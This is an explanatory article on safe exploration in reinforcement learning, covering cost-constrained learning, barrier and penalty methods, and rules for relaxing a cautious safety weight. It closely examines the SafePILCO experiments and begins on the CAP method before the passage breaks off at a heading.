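# Adjusting the trade-off between safety and performance during learning, from a cautious start

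## The trade-off and the ways to adjust it while learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. It has to try actions to find out what they do, so some will be bad, especially at the start, when it knows least about its surroundings. These bad actions hardly matter in a simulator, but they do matter on a real machine. Researchers call this the problem of safe exploration.

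OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test rooms for learning systems, uses the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At first the arm may flail at random, because it has no experience, and it could hit someone working nearby. A fence around the arm would protect people, but nobody can fence off a car that learns on public roads. A more general remedy is to restrict the learner itself, for example by limiting the arm to slow, small movements. The arm is then much less likely to hurt anyone, but it also learns very little about how fast it could work. A compromise is to start with strict settings and relax them as data accumulates. Whether this helps depends on which settings the designer relaxes, by what rule, and how the benefit is measured.

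### Reward, cost and the constrained decision problem

A policy is the rule by which a learner chooses an action in each situation. After every action two numbers come back: a reward r for progress at the task and a cost c for anything unsafe. Over an episode of T steps, the designer wants the policy that solves

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where E is the average over everything that chance decides. The number d is the cost limit, or safety budget, and a policy that keeps to it is feasible. The standard name for the set-up is a constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action, and on nothing earlier.

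*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced Safety Gym, put a simulated robot in a cluttered room that was rearranged at random before every episode. Each step in which the robot did something unsafe, such as touching a fragile vase or entering a danger area, had a cost of 1, and every other step had a cost of 0. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps and the cost limit was 25 per episode, so a robot could stay within the limit while doing something unsafe in 2.5% of its steps on average.

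A designer can subtract a penalty for unsafe behavior from the reward, but the right penalty is hard to choose. In OpenAI's example, a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is too low relative to the fares, the car earns more by driving recklessly. Ray and colleagues add that too severe a penalty can stop the learner from learning anything, and that no formula turns a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training. Even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy does not ensure safety during training. With a constraint, the designer sets the acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Someone still has to write the cost function, and a mistake there can also produce an unsafe learner. Ray and colleagues respond to this objection that the techniques for learning rewards from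 human data can learn costs as well.

The limit applies to the average cost, so it is weaker than it may sound. A robot that incurs no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth averages 25. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial process that must stay below a maximum temperature. The constraint limits the expected cost over many episodes but does not rule out individual occasions when the temperature exceeds the maximum. One remedy, in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to give each action its own threshold, which the algorithm computes from the remaining budget and time.

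Algorithms also differ in when the constraint has to hold. Many aim only for a feasible policy at the end of training. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, require the policy of every training episode to be feasible, because they accept temporary poor performance but not temporary unsafe behavior.

### Which settings can be strict or loose

Four settings recur in the experiments. A large safety weight means more caution, while a large cost limit means less.

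| Setting | What it controls | Cautious direction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety weight | how much reward the learner gives up to avoid a unit of cost | larger |
| Cost limit | how much cost a policy may incur per episode | smaller |
| Confidence margin | how far a prediction must clear the limit before the learner acts on it | wider |
| Reliance on a trusted policy | how much of the time an existing, supposedly safe policy is in control | more |

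The safety weight is the λ in "maximise reward minus λ times cost". It sets how much reward the learner should give up to avoid one unit of cost, but not how much cost the learner will incur in total. If the designer sets a cost limit instead, that limit determines λ.

A learner that predicts the cost of an action before taking it can add a confidence margin to the prediction. If the prediction has mean μ and standard deviation σ, a cautious learner judges the action by the bad end of the plausible range, μ + βσ, an approach called pessimism. With a cost limit of 25, a predicted cost of 20 and a σ of 3, the learner accepts the action at β = 1, where the bound is 23, but rejects it at β = 2, where the bound is 26. The survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) writes the bound as μ − βσ because it measures safety on a scale where higher is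 better. Part of σ is noise that more data can't remove. The rest is model uncertainty, which shrinks as the learner collects data, so the margin can narrow even if β stays fixed.

A trusted policy is an existing policy that the designer believes to be safe, such as one learned from old records or in a simulator. It can serve as a starting point or as a fallback. Wendl and colleagues use it as a fallback. Before each step, their algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come, assuming that the learner takes its proposed action and the trusted policy chooses every action after that. If the sum reaches the budget, the trusted policy takes over immediately.

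### Approaching the limit from inside and from outside

Optimisation theory had two standard ways of turning a constrained problem into an unconstrained one long before anyone applied them to learners. Both approach the same answer, but from opposite sides. A simple example is to maximise x subject to x ≤ 1, where x could be the speed of the robot arm and 1 the highest safe speed. The answer is x = 1.

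A logarithmic barrier replaces the constraint with a term that falls without bound as x gets close to 1:

maximise x + η ln(1 − x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 = η/(1 − x), so x = 1 − η. A strength η of 0.5 puts the arm at half the maximum safe speed, 0.1 puts it at 0.9 of that speed, and 0.01 at 0.99. Starting with a high η and lowering it relaxes the initial caution, and every solution along the way is safe.

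A quadratic penalty charges only for the excess:

maximise x − (w/2) · max(0, x − 1)²

Setting the derivative to zero now gives 1 = w(x − 1), so x = 1 + 1/w. The arm moves at 1.5 times the safe speed with a weight of 2, 1.1 times with a weight of 10, and 1.01 times with a weight of 100. Raising w therefore moves the arm from a permissive start toward the safe speed, but every solution along the way exceeds the limit.

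These results do not depend on the problem being so small. The teaching notes *Constrained Optimization Algorithms* work through minimising x² + 3x with x at least 0. The penalty solution is −3/(2 + w), which is negative for every finite weight w, while the barrier solution is always positive. Lange (2013), in *Penalty and Barrier Methods*, describes the general pattern, in which the penalty constant gradually increases to infinity and the barrier constant gradually decreases to zero. In practice, both sequences of solutions converge to the solution of the constrained problem.

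The same behaviour appears in work on learners. In *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025), the solution with a barrier approaches the solution of the original decision problem as η falls. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a penalty factor, and the remaining violation is inversely proportional to it, like the 1/w above. While the violation is too large, the algorithm repeatedly scales the factor up, stopping at a ceiling so that training does not become unstable.

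Which side of the limit a method starts from matters more in learning than on paper, because a learner carries out the intermediate solutions. For the robot arm, a speed of 1.5 on the way to 1.01 is a real movement at one and a half times the safe speed, and this is the basic argument for a cautious start. A barrier, however, needs a feasible policy to begin with, because the logarithm is undefined beyond the limit. Weakening the barrier can also cause problems. *CSPO* (2026) notes that in an earlier barrier method for policies, a closer fit to the true limit brings steeper gradients near the boundary. And a barrier alone doesn't stop a learner from crossing the limit if it misjudges its distance or takes too long a step. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, addressed both dangers with confidence bounds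 and an adaptive step size. They proved that, from a feasible start and under their regularity assumptions, every policy the algorithm runs in training stays feasible with high probability.

### Four families of update rule

Most rules in use for deciding when to change the setting, and by how much, belong to one of four families. To compare the families, we can run them on the same numbers. Suppose the safety weight starts at 10, the cost limit is 25, and the costs measured in six successive rounds are 40, 32, 27, 22, 18 and 19.

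**Multiplying and dividing.** This rule multiplies the weight by 1.5 if the measured cost is above 25, divides it by 1.5 if the cost is below 20, and leaves it unchanged in between. It is a feedback rule, meaning that measured or predicted safety determines the change. SafePILCO uses this kind of rule, raising its weight after a failed safety check and lowering it after a passed one. In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) use a version without the middle range. They raise one of their weights by a constant factor when too few runs in a batch are feasible and otherwise lower it by another factor, keeping it between a floor and a ceiling. They tested the method on a hybrid vehicle that must finish a trip of 3,605 steps with its battery charge inside a set band. The average rate of sustained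 feasibility was 75.4%, against 27.4% for a standard method. The algorithms also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the update rule.

The steps for tightening and relaxing a constraint can differ in size. *Let the Agent Steer* (2026), on tuning a commercial ranking system, uses a step of 0.25 to tighten and 0.08 to relax, on the grounds that a broken constraint (such as a collapse in advertising revenue) does more harm than one that is somewhat too tight.

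**Adding in proportion to the excess.** This rule subtracts the limit, 25, from the measured cost, halves the difference, and adds it to the weight, so the weight falls when the cost is under the limit. It is also a feedback rule, and algorithms usually use it to adjust a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that typically starts low and then changes in response to violations. *Autonomous Adaptive Solver Selection for Chemistry Integration via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simple version, with numerical error in place of safety cost: new weight = old weight + 0.001 × (measured violation − a small allowance), kept between 0 and 100.

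**A fixed schedule** lowers the weight by 2 every round until it reaches zero, whatever the costs are. In *RBGA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use such a schedule to phase out a trusted guide policy for a robotic hand. The learner may take the actions of this guide, which was trained on recorded data, for a certain number of steps at the start of each episode, and that number falls linearly to zero over training. Yu and colleagues point out that the schedule alone doesn't prevent unsafe actions, because the guide can go wrong in situations the recorded data don't cover, so they add a check at every step against the episode's remaining budget. A schedule can also run from loose to strict. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), the working limit starts at the learner's current cost and shrinks to the real limit.

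A **penalty on uncertainty** multiplies the model uncertainty by a constant coefficient, so it shrinks as data comes in. The error of a simple average of n measurements shrinks as 1/√n, so 10/√n is a reasonable stand-in for the penalty. Wendl and colleagues penalise uncertainty in this way when they estimate how high the trusted policy's cost might be. The penalty is added to the predicted cost rather than multiplied by it, but the difference is unimportant for tracking how the penalty changes over time.

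The table gives the weight used in each round. The cost measured in a round affects the feedback rules starting in the next round.

| Round | Measured cost | Multiply or divide by 1.5 | Add half the excess | Fixed schedule | Uncertainty penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 32 | 15 | 17.5 | 8 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 27 | 22.5 | 21 | 6 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 22 | 33.75 | 22 | 4 | 5 |
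| 5 | 18 | 33.75 | 20.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 19 | 22.5 | 17 | 0 | 4.1 |
| 7 | not yet measured | 15 | 14 | 0 | 3.8 |

The cost is over the limit in each of the first three rounds, yet both the fixed schedule and the uncertainty penalty relax. By round 4, the schedule has cut the weight by 60% and the uncertainty penalty has halved. The uncertainty penalty has some justification for relaxing, since it falls as the learner gets more data, and a learner with a better model should be able to predict which actions are high-cost. But if the model is confident and wrong, nothing in the rule raises the penalty again. The fixed schedule lacks even that justification, because it is set before training from a guess about how fast the learner will improve.

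Both feedback rules adjust the weight in the right direction but late, reaching their highest weight in round 4, when the cost first drops below 25. Multiplication overshoots more because it raises the weight by the same percentage for the excess of 2 in round 3 as for the excess of 15 in round 1. But it doesn't depend on units. *Let the Agent Steer* has constraints with weights of 1,000 and 80,000 in the same system. The same percentage step suits both, while a fixed additive step would be too big for one or too small for the other.

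The starting weight of 10 wasn't cautious in this example, because the first measured cost was 40. If that cost had been 12, the multiplying rule would have immediately lowered the weight to 6.7, and the adding rule would have lowered it to 3.5. Whether a starting weight is strict depends on the task, and the designer often can't tell until the first measurements.

The example is also unrealistic in an important way, because all four columns share the same costs. In reality the costs would depend on the weight. A learner with a weight of 33.75 in round 4 would behave quite differently from one with a weight of 4, and under the fixed schedule the cost might never have fallen to 22. Under a feedback rule the cost would probably fall, the weight would then fall too, and the cost would rise again. So the table shows how each rule sets the weight for a given record of costs, but experiments are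 needed to find out which rule is safest.

### Three outcomes to keep apart

The right measure for such an experiment depends on what "safer learning" means. The phrase can mean at least three things, and a cautious start may help with one of them and hurt another.

Training violations are breaches of the constraint that happen while the system is learning. Ray and colleagues measure them by the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. In their environments, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode just met the limit. They acknowledge that a run that swings between very safe and very unsafe can have the same cost rate as a steady one. How many violations are tolerable depends on what a violation is. Kim and colleagues allow for a budget of failures. This budget may be fairly large if a failure only crashes an expensive simulation,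 but many of the algorithms in their survey set it to zero.

The accuracy of the learned model is a separate concern that applies only to learners that build a model of their surroundings. Kim and colleagues distinguish problems where the goal is to find the best option from problems where the goal is to learn an unknown function, with unsafe trials restricted in both. A cautious learner gathers its data from a small, familiar region, so its model may be excellent there but poor near the safety limit, where the best policies often lie. Ray and colleagues remark that learners without a model have to keep running into unsafe events to learn about them, unless they store and reuse past experience.

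The final policy, the one in use when learning ends, has to be judged on both reward and cost, because a policy can look good on one and do badly on the other. On the four-legged robot in Safety Gym, one of the standard constrained algorithms finished with almost no excess cost, about 2% of that of its unconstrained counterpart, but its normalised reward was 0.0, meaning the robot achieved nothing.

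In a language-model experiment by Chen and colleagues, their barrier method ran no infeasible policy during training and raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74. The comparison method, which adjusts its weight according to the violations, was infeasible in 43.5% of its training iterations and ended at 2.94. The experiment was small (three runs, eight trainable parameters, simulated human judges), but the comparison method's higher score is hard to explain by constraint violations alone, because its feasible policies still averaged 2.86.

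## SafePILCO: a safety weight raised after a failed check and lowered after a safe one

In the worked example above, the feedback rules raised the safety weight only after the system had incurred too much cost. A learner with a model of its surroundings can raise the weight earlier, because it can try a policy on the model first. *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models* (Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts, 2017) introduces such a learner, first called SafePen and later SafePILCO. SafePILCO runs a policy on the real system only if the model predicts a high enough probability of staying safe. Otherwise it raises the safety weight and searches again.

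They also reported that starting with a high weight is a good strategy. The early policies are then safe enough to run, the data from those runs make the model more accurate, and the better model leads to better policies as the weight comes down. If that is right, a cautious start reduces training violations and improves both the model and the final policy. Their experiments allow a partial check of this claim.

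### A model with error bars

SafePILCO extends PILCO (Probabilistic Inference for Learning Control), a method for learning to control machines such as robots from very few trials. As Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen describe in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015), PILCO first acts at random and records what happens. It then repeatedly fits a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, improves the policy using only this model, and runs the improved policy for one episode to collect more data. Most of the trial and error happens inside the model, where it uses only computing time.

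The danger is that the model may be wrong. After a handful of trials, many models fit the data equally well but make different predictions for states the system hasn't visited. Deisenroth and colleagues point out that a method that picks just one of these models makes essentially arbitrary predictions for those states, with full confidence.

PILCO therefore uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a standard deviation to every prediction. It assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs. A function called the kernel sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance, and the usual choice is

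k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is the length scale and s² is the variance before any data come in. Given measured outputs y, the prediction at a new point has

mean = k\*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y and variance = s² − k\*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k\*

Here K holds the kernel values between the measured points, k\* holds those between the new point and the measured points, and σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise. With a single noiseless measurement and s = 1, the standard deviation is 0 at the measured point, 0.47 at half a length scale away, 0.80 at one length scale, and 0.98 or more beyond about two, where the model is almost as uncertain as before the measurement. In SafePILCO, the input is the state and the action, and the output is the change in state over one time step.

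### Predicting the safety of a whole episode

To judge a policy, the learner predicts many steps ahead by feeding each prediction back into the model as the next input. Each of these inputs is a probability distribution instead of a single state. A normal distribution that passes through a curved function doesn't stay normal, and the exact result is usually impossible to compute. PILCO instead calculates the result's mean and variance and uses a normal distribution with those values, an approximation called moment matching.

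The substitution can give very inaccurate probabilities for rare events, which are the ones that matter for safety. For example, if x is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then x² has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. If values of x² above 5 are unsafe, the true risk is 2.5%, but a normal distribution with the mean and variance of x² gives 0.2%.

With a normal distribution for each step t, the learner can calculate q_t, the probability that the system is in the safe region at that step. SafePILCO multiplies these to estimate the probability of staying safe throughout:

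Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

An episode in the main experiment has 50 steps, so a 0.99 probability of staying safe at each step gives a Q of about 0.6. To reach a Q of 0.9, the risk per step has to average about 0.2%.

The product treats the steps as independent. This often makes it too pessimistic, because the unsafe steps tend to belong to the same few trajectories. If one trajectory in a hundred were unsafe at every step and the others never were, the true probability of a safe episode would be 0.99, but the product would be about 0.6. Q can therefore be too high or too low. Computing the joint probability directly is hard, as *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) notes in an overview of this kind of controller.

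### The objective and the loop

SafePILCO looks for the policy that maximises

J = R + ξQ

where R is the expected total reward and ξ is the safety weight. In the standard version, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and is highest at the target. Since Q can't exceed 1, ξ is the most that safety can be worth, measured in time steps spent at the target. At ξ = 1, making a policy certain to be safe instead of certain to crash is worth one such step. An optimiser with that objective will readily choose an unsafe policy if it reaches the target sooner.

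The learner therefore checks every policy before running it. Polymenakos (2020), in *Safe Model Based Policy Search*, his doctoral thesis, gives the multipliers:

1. Act at random, record the data and fit the model.
2. Search for the policy with the highest J, using the model alone.
3. Calculate Q for that policy.
4. If Q is below the threshold (0.9 at the junction), block the policy, multiply ξ by 1.5 and return to step 2.
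5. If Q is above the threshold, run the policy for one episode and refit the model with the new data. If Q was also above a second, higher limit, multiply ξ by 0.75. Return to step 2 unless the task is solved or the budget is used up.

SafePILCO raises ξ when the model predicts too much risk, before the policy runs on the real system. If ξ starts too low, the learner wastes some computation on policies that the check then blocks, but this causes no accidents as long as the model is right. The check sets how much risk is acceptable, while ξ only steers the search toward policies that will pass. A low starting weight is therefore much less dangerous here than in a method that has to observe violations before it reacts.

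The two multipliers also make the rule tighten faster than it relaxes. One failed check followed by one easy pass leaves ξ 12.5% higher than before, and undoing two failures takes about three easy passes.

Step 1 has no such protection, because the learner collects its first data with random actions, before it has a model to check them with. In the experiments, the learner began acting cautiously only after one random episode at the junction, six in a heating task and ten in a swimming task. Polymenakos notes that any existing data, such as recordings of an expert operating the system, could replace these random episodes.

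### Collisions at a junction

In the main experiment, two simulated cars approach a junction, and the learner controls one of them by accelerating or braking. A collision means both cars are within a set distance of the junction, such as 10 metres, at the same time. The cars start 50 to 70 metres away at 10 metres per second, in six combinations, most of which would lead to a collision if neither car changed speed. The learner earns reward for getting its own car across.

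Polymenakos and colleagues gave each method 48 runs of up to 15 episodes. The comparison method had a fixed safety weight and no check, so it ran every policy it found. The cost in the last column measures only how well the car does its task, and lower is better.

| Method | Episodes run | Collisions | Collisions per 100 episodes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePILCO | 526 | 30 | 5.7 | 8.89 |
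| Fixed ξ = 1 | 720 | 614 | 85.3 | 5.06 |
| Fixed ξ = 10 | 720 | 32 | 4.4 | 9.87 |
| Fixed ξ = 20 | 720 | 81 | 11.3 | 9.96 |

SafePILCO stayed well within its permitted risk of 10% per episode, but the fixed weight of 10 was slightly safer per episode. The two methods had almost the same number of collisions only because SafePILCO ran 27% fewer episodes. The difference in collision rates is about one standard error, even if we treat all episodes as independent, so the safety result is best read as a tie. SafePILCO's cost was 10% lower.

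SafePILCO's bigger advantage is that nobody had to know beforehand that 10 was a good weight. A designer who guessed 1 would have discovered through hundreds of collisions that it was too low, whereas SafePILCO uses its model to detect when a weight is too low.

Surprisingly, doubling the weight to ξ = 20 led to two and a half times as many collisions. Polymenakos and colleagues cite the table as evidence that the fixed-weight method is sensitive to the choice of ξ, but don't explain why collisions increased. One possible cause is that the search finds only a local optimum and may do worse with a steeper penalty. Another is that a heavier weight favours policies that the model predicts are safe, and those predictions may be wrong early on. A larger weight did not reliably make the learner more cautious, which is a problem for the advice to start high, since a high starting weight may not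 be safe.

The comparison also changes several things at once. SafePILCO checks its policies and adapts its weight, while the fixed-weight method does neither. The fixed-weight method also used a different safety term, a smooth penalty for coming near unsafe states, as in earlier work on PILCO. A weight of 10 therefore doesn't mean the same thing in both methods.

In another experiment, with 32 runs per version, Polymenakos and colleagues kept the check and the adaptive weight and changed only the safety term. The standard version, with Q, had 12 collisions in 327 episodes, and the smooth penalty had 8 in 412. Replacing Q with its logarithm gave 4 in 166, and replacing it with the sum of the q_t gave 11 in 315. The last two versions failed to find an acceptable policy in 4 and 6 runs, respectively. The standard version's collision rate was 3.7% here and 5.7% in the main experiment, so a difference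 of a couple of percentage points between methods is weak evidence that one is safer.

### Two starting weights

A smaller experiment isolates the rule for ξ by comparing methods that all use the smooth penalty and differ only in whether they check policies and how they change ξ. The total of 240 episodes for the methods without a check corresponds to 16 runs of 15 episodes.

| Rule for ξ | Starting ξ | Episodes run | Collisions | Average cost |
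|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no check | 5 | 240 | 36 | 7.54 |
| Fixed, no check | 10 | 240 | 0 | 13.31 |
| Check, ξ can only rise | 5 | 138 | 0 | 14.45 |
| Check, ξ can rise and fall (SafePILCO) | 5 | 97 | 1 | 14.51 |
| Check, ξ can rise and fall (SafePILCO) | 10 | 138 | 2 | 12.66 |

The check helped when the weight started too low. At a starting weight of 5, the collision rate was 15% without the check and 1% or less with it, but with the check the cost was almost twice as high and there were far fewer episodes. At a weight of 10, there were no collisions left for the check to prevent, and the fixed-weight method had none.

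That last figure is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where a fixed weight of 10 led to 32 collisions in 720 episodes. At that rate, 240 episodes would produce about 11 collisions. The average cost for the same weight is also much higher here, 13.31 against 9.87, so the settings probably differed in some other way. Comparing methods within each table is therefore safer than comparing them across tables.

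Lowering the weight after an easily passed check brought no visible benefit. When ξ started at 5, the version that could only raise it ended with practically the same cost as the version that could also lower it, and had one collision fewer. Polymenakos and colleagues conclude that the adaptive weight performs similarly or better and is more robust to the starting value. These results fit "similarly", but they give little reason to think that lowering the weight itself improved the policy. The experiment did not include a weight that started at 10 and could only rise, which would have been a useful comparison.

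### Heating two rooms and swimming

The other two tasks vary more in difficulty. In the heating task, two rooms share one air supply. The first room starts at 15°C and should reach 20°C, while the second is already at 20°C and must stay below 20.5°C. If the learner heats the first room too aggressively, the second overheats. The learner started with 72 hours of data and then controlled the simulated building for five 12-hour episodes, with a permitted risk of 5% per episode. Polymenakos and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs.

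Plain PILCO, which does not account for the limit, violated it in 4.5 of the 5 episodes on average. SafePILCO never violated it, and its temperature error was 0.95, compared with 0.94 for plain PILCO. A fixed penalty with a weight of 2 also prevented all violations, but its error was 1.24. The standard deviations are between 0.3 and 0.4, so the gap between 0.95 and 1.24 is suggestive but not conclusive. Still, this is the best result for the method, because it prevented all violations with almost no loss of performance.

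The swimmer is a simulated robot with two joints that moves through a thick fluid. It has eight state variables and nonlinear dynamics. Polymenakos and colleagues limited the joint angles because extreme angles could damage a real robot. Without the limit, the robot often learned to bend its first joint with full force, like a paddle. This brings a high reward early in the episode, but the robot then gets stuck in that position. Each of the ten runs had ten random episodes followed by up to ten with a learned policy.

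| Method | Episodes with a violation (of 10) | Steps with a violation | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ξ = 1 | 7.4 | 59.2 | 10.63 |
| Fixed ξ = 10 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 4.80 |
| SafePILCO | 1.0 | 3.2 | 7.63 |

SafePILCO falls between the two fixed weights on both safety and performance. Its violation rate is exactly the permitted 10%, or slightly higher if the check blocked any of the ten episodes. The heavier fixed weight was more than three times as safe but achieved much less, so the better choice between them depends on how bad a violation is. The counts leave out the initial random episodes, which make up at least half of the data.

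In *SafePILCO*, Polymenakos, Rontsis and colleagues (2020) released the method as a software package and tested it again with different settings. On a similar junction task with a permitted risk of 5%, ten runs produced no violations, and the check blocked an average of 1.4 of 8 episodes. On the swimmer, they doubled the permitted risk to 20% and began with 15 random episodes. Runs averaged 0.4 violations, and the check blocked an average of 1.1 of 12 episodes. The method stayed within its limits in both tests, but neither included another method or starting weight for comparison, so they can't show whether starting with a high weight helps.

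### Did the cautious start produce a better model?

In the conference version of *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2019) say they "have observed" an advantage to a high starting weight, but they say this while describing the algorithm and cite no experiment for it. They also write that the starting value has no significant effect on SafePILCO's results at the junction. The two statements could both be true if the advantage is small, but a small advantage is a weak reason to start high.

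The only direct evidence is the comparison between starting weights of 5 and 10, which fits parts of the explanation. With the higher starting weight, the learner ran 138 episodes instead of 97, so it collected more data, and its average cost was 13% lower. It also had 2 collisions instead of 1, or 1.4 per 100 episodes instead of 1.0, but these numbers are too small to show whether either starting weight was safer.

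The two starting points are also close together. Each failed check multiplies ξ by 1.5, so a learner that starts at 5 is above 10 after two failures, neither of which involves the real system. A start of 1 or 100 would have been a stronger test.

One step in the explanation is that the model becomes more accurate, but nobody measured this. Chapter 5 of the thesis covers SafePILCO in detail but contains no measurement of model error. The heating results include a root-mean-square error, but this is the distance between the room temperatures and their targets, so it measures the controller and not the model. Polymenakos states that he does not try to estimate or bound the modelling error and relies on the Gaussian process's own variance. A later chapter compares predictions with real trajectories, but in its main control example, a car that has to climb a hill, the model learned from 500 random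 actions and not from a cautious learner's data.

A proper test would train learners from low and high starting weights, stop them after the same number of real episodes, and compare their models' errors on the same set of states, including some near the safety limit. The junction task would be a poor choice for this test because its dynamics are linear, like those of the heating task, so a model can become accurate with little data whatever the starting weight.

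There are also reasons to expect the opposite effect. PILCO has a built-in tendency to explore, which Deisenroth and colleagues attribute to the shape of its cost function. Far from the target, an uncertain prediction has a lower expected cost than a certain one, because part of a wide distribution reaches the target. The learner therefore visits states where its model is poor, and the resulting data improve the model there. Near the target, it favours outcomes it can predict.

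A safety term works against this tendency whenever the uncertain outcomes include unsafe ones. Suppose the target is at 0, the reward is exp(−x²/2), and everything beyond 4 is unsafe. Two actions both have a predicted position of 3, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with a standard deviation of 2. The expected reward is 0.01 for the predictable action and 0.18 for the uncertain one, but the uncertain action has a 31% chance of ending in the unsafe region. With J = R + ξQ, the learner chooses the uncertain action only if ξ is below about 0.55. With a higher weight, it chooses the predictable action and learns almost nothing about the rest of the space.

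A high weight doesn't always suppress exploration. If the unsafe region is far away, a wide distribution hardly lowers Q, so the learner can explore freely. Data near the limit will still be scarce, though.

The check can also stop the learning. A blocked policy yields no data, so the model stays as uncertain as before, and the next policy may fail for the same reason. Raising ξ helps only if there is a policy that the current model predicts to be safe enough. In one of the 48 junction runs, the learner never found such a policy, so it never interacted with the system. Polymenakos explains that this usually happens because the model has too little training data, which makes its predictions so uncertain that policies that may well be safe fail the check. He considers this a legitimate outcome, and for a dangerous machine it may be the right one.

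A high starting weight therefore yields more data than a low one when a check blocks the policies that the low weight produces. A learner without a check collects the most data, since it ran all 240 of its episodes. So the benefit of the high starting weight, if it is real, is that the learner spends less time blocked.

### How far the check can be trusted

SafePILCO guarantees that only policies that are safe according to the current model will run. Whether those policies are actually safe depends on the model and on the method of predicting ahead. Using the usual kernel means assuming that the system changes smoothly. This assumption is reasonable for a car or a heated room, but Polymenakos notes that it fails for systems in which objects make and break contact. He also assumes that the learner can observe the full state and that a single normal distribution describes each prediction well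 enough.

Moment matching can fail even when the model is correct. Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues (2019) warn in *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes* that it can underestimate uncertainty, so SafePILCO's check may let unsafe policies through. The thesis gives the example of a system that pulls every state between −1 and 1 toward 0 and leaves all other states where they are. If the starting state has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.6, about a fifth of the trajectories start outside that range and stay there, but moment matching predicts that the spread shrinks to almost nothing. A safety check based on this prediction would miss those trajectories.

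Polymenakos and colleagues propose replacing the check with a mathematical bound. For each time step, they calculate a region that contains the model's trajectories with at least a chosen probability. In the thesis's hill-climbing example, the regions were meant to contain at least 90% of trajectories, and 91.6% of 1,000 simulated ones stayed inside. But the method takes much more computation, so Polymenakos recommends it only for the final check, not the search, which may evaluate a policy 50 to 100 times. The bound removes the error from predicting ahead, but it assumes that the real system behaves like a draw from the Gaussian process, so any error in the model remains.

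Other methods, such as MC-PILCO, avoid moment matching by simulating many possible trajectories. *Model-based Policy Search for Partially Measurable Systems* (2021) compares MC-PILCO with PILCO on swinging up a pole attached to a cart. After five trials, MC-PILCO succeeded in 100% of cases and PILCO in 42%. This test had no safety constraint, but it suggests that PILCO is a weak basis for SafePILCO's performance as well as its safety.

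More recent methods sample entire models of the system. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) plans with a finite set of sampled models and discards those that new observations contradict. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a policy to be safe on all the sampled models. With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be close to the true system, so the policy is very likely to be safe on the true system too. The number of samples needed for this guarantee is calculated for the worst case, and the guarantee also requires a well-calibrated model, meaning one whose uncertainty estimates match its real errors.

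*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also addresses the problem of blocked episodes, by having a backup policy take over only for actions that the model predicts to be unsafe. The learner can then continue and collect data in episodes that SafePILCO would have cancelled. This requires a safe backup policy from the start, and the guarantee again depends on the calibration of the Gaussian process.

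SafePILCO adjusts the safety weight ξ using only the model's predictions, so a badly calibrated model also affects how ξ changes. If a policy passes the check easily and then causes a collision, the rule still lowers ξ. The collision affects ξ only through the data it adds to the model. If the refitted model still predicts too little risk, the rule can keep lowering ξ while the real system continues to have collisions.

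## CAP: a penalty on model uncertainty, scaled by measured cost

CAP, short for Conservative and Adaptive Penalty, also plans with a learned model, but unlike SafePILCO it sets its level of caution by the cost that the real system incurs. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the predicted cost c(s, a) of taking action a in state s with

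c(s, a) + κ · u(s, a)

where u is the model's uncertainty about that action and κ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The learner looks for the policy with the highest reward whose inflated cost stays within the limit. An unfamiliar action can therefore use up the budget even if the model predicts no harm.

CAP otherwise follows the same loop as SafePILCO, starting from random actions, but it has no check that blocks a policy. In the robot experiment below, the planner draws 500 action sequences and keeps the 50 with the highest reward among those that meet the constraint. If fewer than 50 meet it, the planner instead keeps the 50 with the lowest cost. The learner therefore always gets new data, but it may have to act on a plan that its own model predicts is unsafe.

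### Why a large enough penalty guarantees safety

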